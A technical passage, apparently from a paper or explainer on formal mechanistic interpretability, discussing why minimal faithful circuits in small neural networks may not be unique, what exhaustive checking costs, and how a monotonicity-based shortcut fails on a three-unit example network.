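More than one circuit can meet a combination of these guarantees. Suppose a search on the three-unit network tries single units in the order v1, v2, v3 and returns the first faithful one. It returns {v1} for practically any sample of inputs between 0 and 1, so the voting procedure certifies that v1 is in the circuit and v3 is not. A verifier confirms that {v1} matches the network on the whole range, and no smaller circuit works. Another search that tries v3 first returns {v3}, with the same guarantees. Each result is stable because each search always tries the units in the same order.

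Guaranteeing that a circuit is unique requires ruling out every other candidate circuit. In the smallest network that *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* tested, the greedy search took about 23 seconds per check, so checking all 256 subsets of the network's eight components would take a little over an hour and a half. Checking every subset of the MNIST network's 31 neurons the same way would take more than a thousand years.

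If faithfulness were monotone, only n + 1 checks would be needed to tell whether a network of n components has a single subset-minimal faithful circuit. The first n checks remove each component from the full network separately to find those whose removal breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain all of these components. The last check tests whether they form a faithful circuit together. If they do, it is the only subset-minimal one, and if they don't, there are at least two. These checks would take about ten minutes for the MNIST network. In the OR network with two copies of the input, removing either copy alone changes nothing, so the set of required components is empty and there must be more than one minimal circuit.

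The shortcut gives the wrong answer when faithfulness isn't monotone. In the three-unit network, removing any single unit breaks the output, so the shortcut would return the full network as the only minimal circuit, although {v1} and {v3} each work alone.
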